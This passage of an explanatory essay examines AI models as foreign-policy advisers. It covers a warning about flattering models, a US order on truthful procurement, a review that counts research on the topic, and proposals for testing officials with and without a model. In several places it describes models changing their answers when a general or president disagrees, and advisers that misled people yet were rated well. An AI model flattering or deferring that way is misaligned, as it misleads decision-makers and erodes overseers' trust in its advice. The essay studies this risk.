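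The warning shows that the concern is not limited to American academics, but it describes a risk and is not evidence that a Chinese commander has been misled. The defects it describes are close to those Janis listed for groupthink, except that they come from a machine instead of a group.

American guidance addresses flattery less directly. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model that met these requirements would flatter less, but the order is mainly about political bias and does not mention flattery. An agency could comply by testing a model on factual questions without finding out whether it changes its answers when a general disagrees.

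### What researchers can see from outside

In a study presented in July 2026, Pozniak and Sania tried to measure how much public research there is on AI systems for foreign policy. They screened 79,954 records of research published since 2018, mostly by title and abstract. A keyword search and further checks reduced these to 1,370 candidates, which they classified with the help of language models. They found 12 relevant papers. Five evaluated AI on real foreign policy subjects, such as escalation and territorial disputes, and seven used substitutes, mainly the board game Diplomacy.

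The proportion, 0.015 per cent, seems worse than it is, because most research on AI has no reason to mention foreign policy. The count is also probably too low. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the rejected records and found no relevant papers, but if the search had wrongly rejected 0.6 per cent of the records, or about 470 papers, a random sample of 500 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. Their list of five also omits the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which they cite elsewhere in the same paper.

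A more generous count would still not change the main point, because none of the five studies follows officials who use a model in their work. They examine models, or compare models with experts in a simulated crisis. Pozniak and Sania propose starting from particular tasks, such as listing options. Testers would check whether the list included less escalatory alternatives and the objections a red team would raise. They would then compare the work of officials alone, the model alone, and the two together, which would be a much better test of an AI dissenter than another ranking of models.

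Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may already run their own classified tests. But states have strategic reasons to hide which models they use and for what. Suppliers have commercial reasons to say little about failures, and often don't know about them. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from its government customers about Claude's performance. It could not check this feedback against the conversations, and in the experiments on AI advice, people often thought well of advisers that had misled them.

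There is no public field evidence on whether an AI adviser has talked a leader into or out of a bad decision. Historians waited about twenty-five years for the first transcripts of Kennedy's ExComm tapes, which changed their view of how the group had worked. A president's conversations with a model could be just as revealing, and DiNapoli suggests that Congress could fund such a model on the condition that the prompts, answers and logs are kept. Historians could then see whether the president had revealed his preference before asking for advice, and whether the model had changed its answer when he pushed back. To learn what he would have decided without the model, they would also need him to have written down his intended decision before consulting it.
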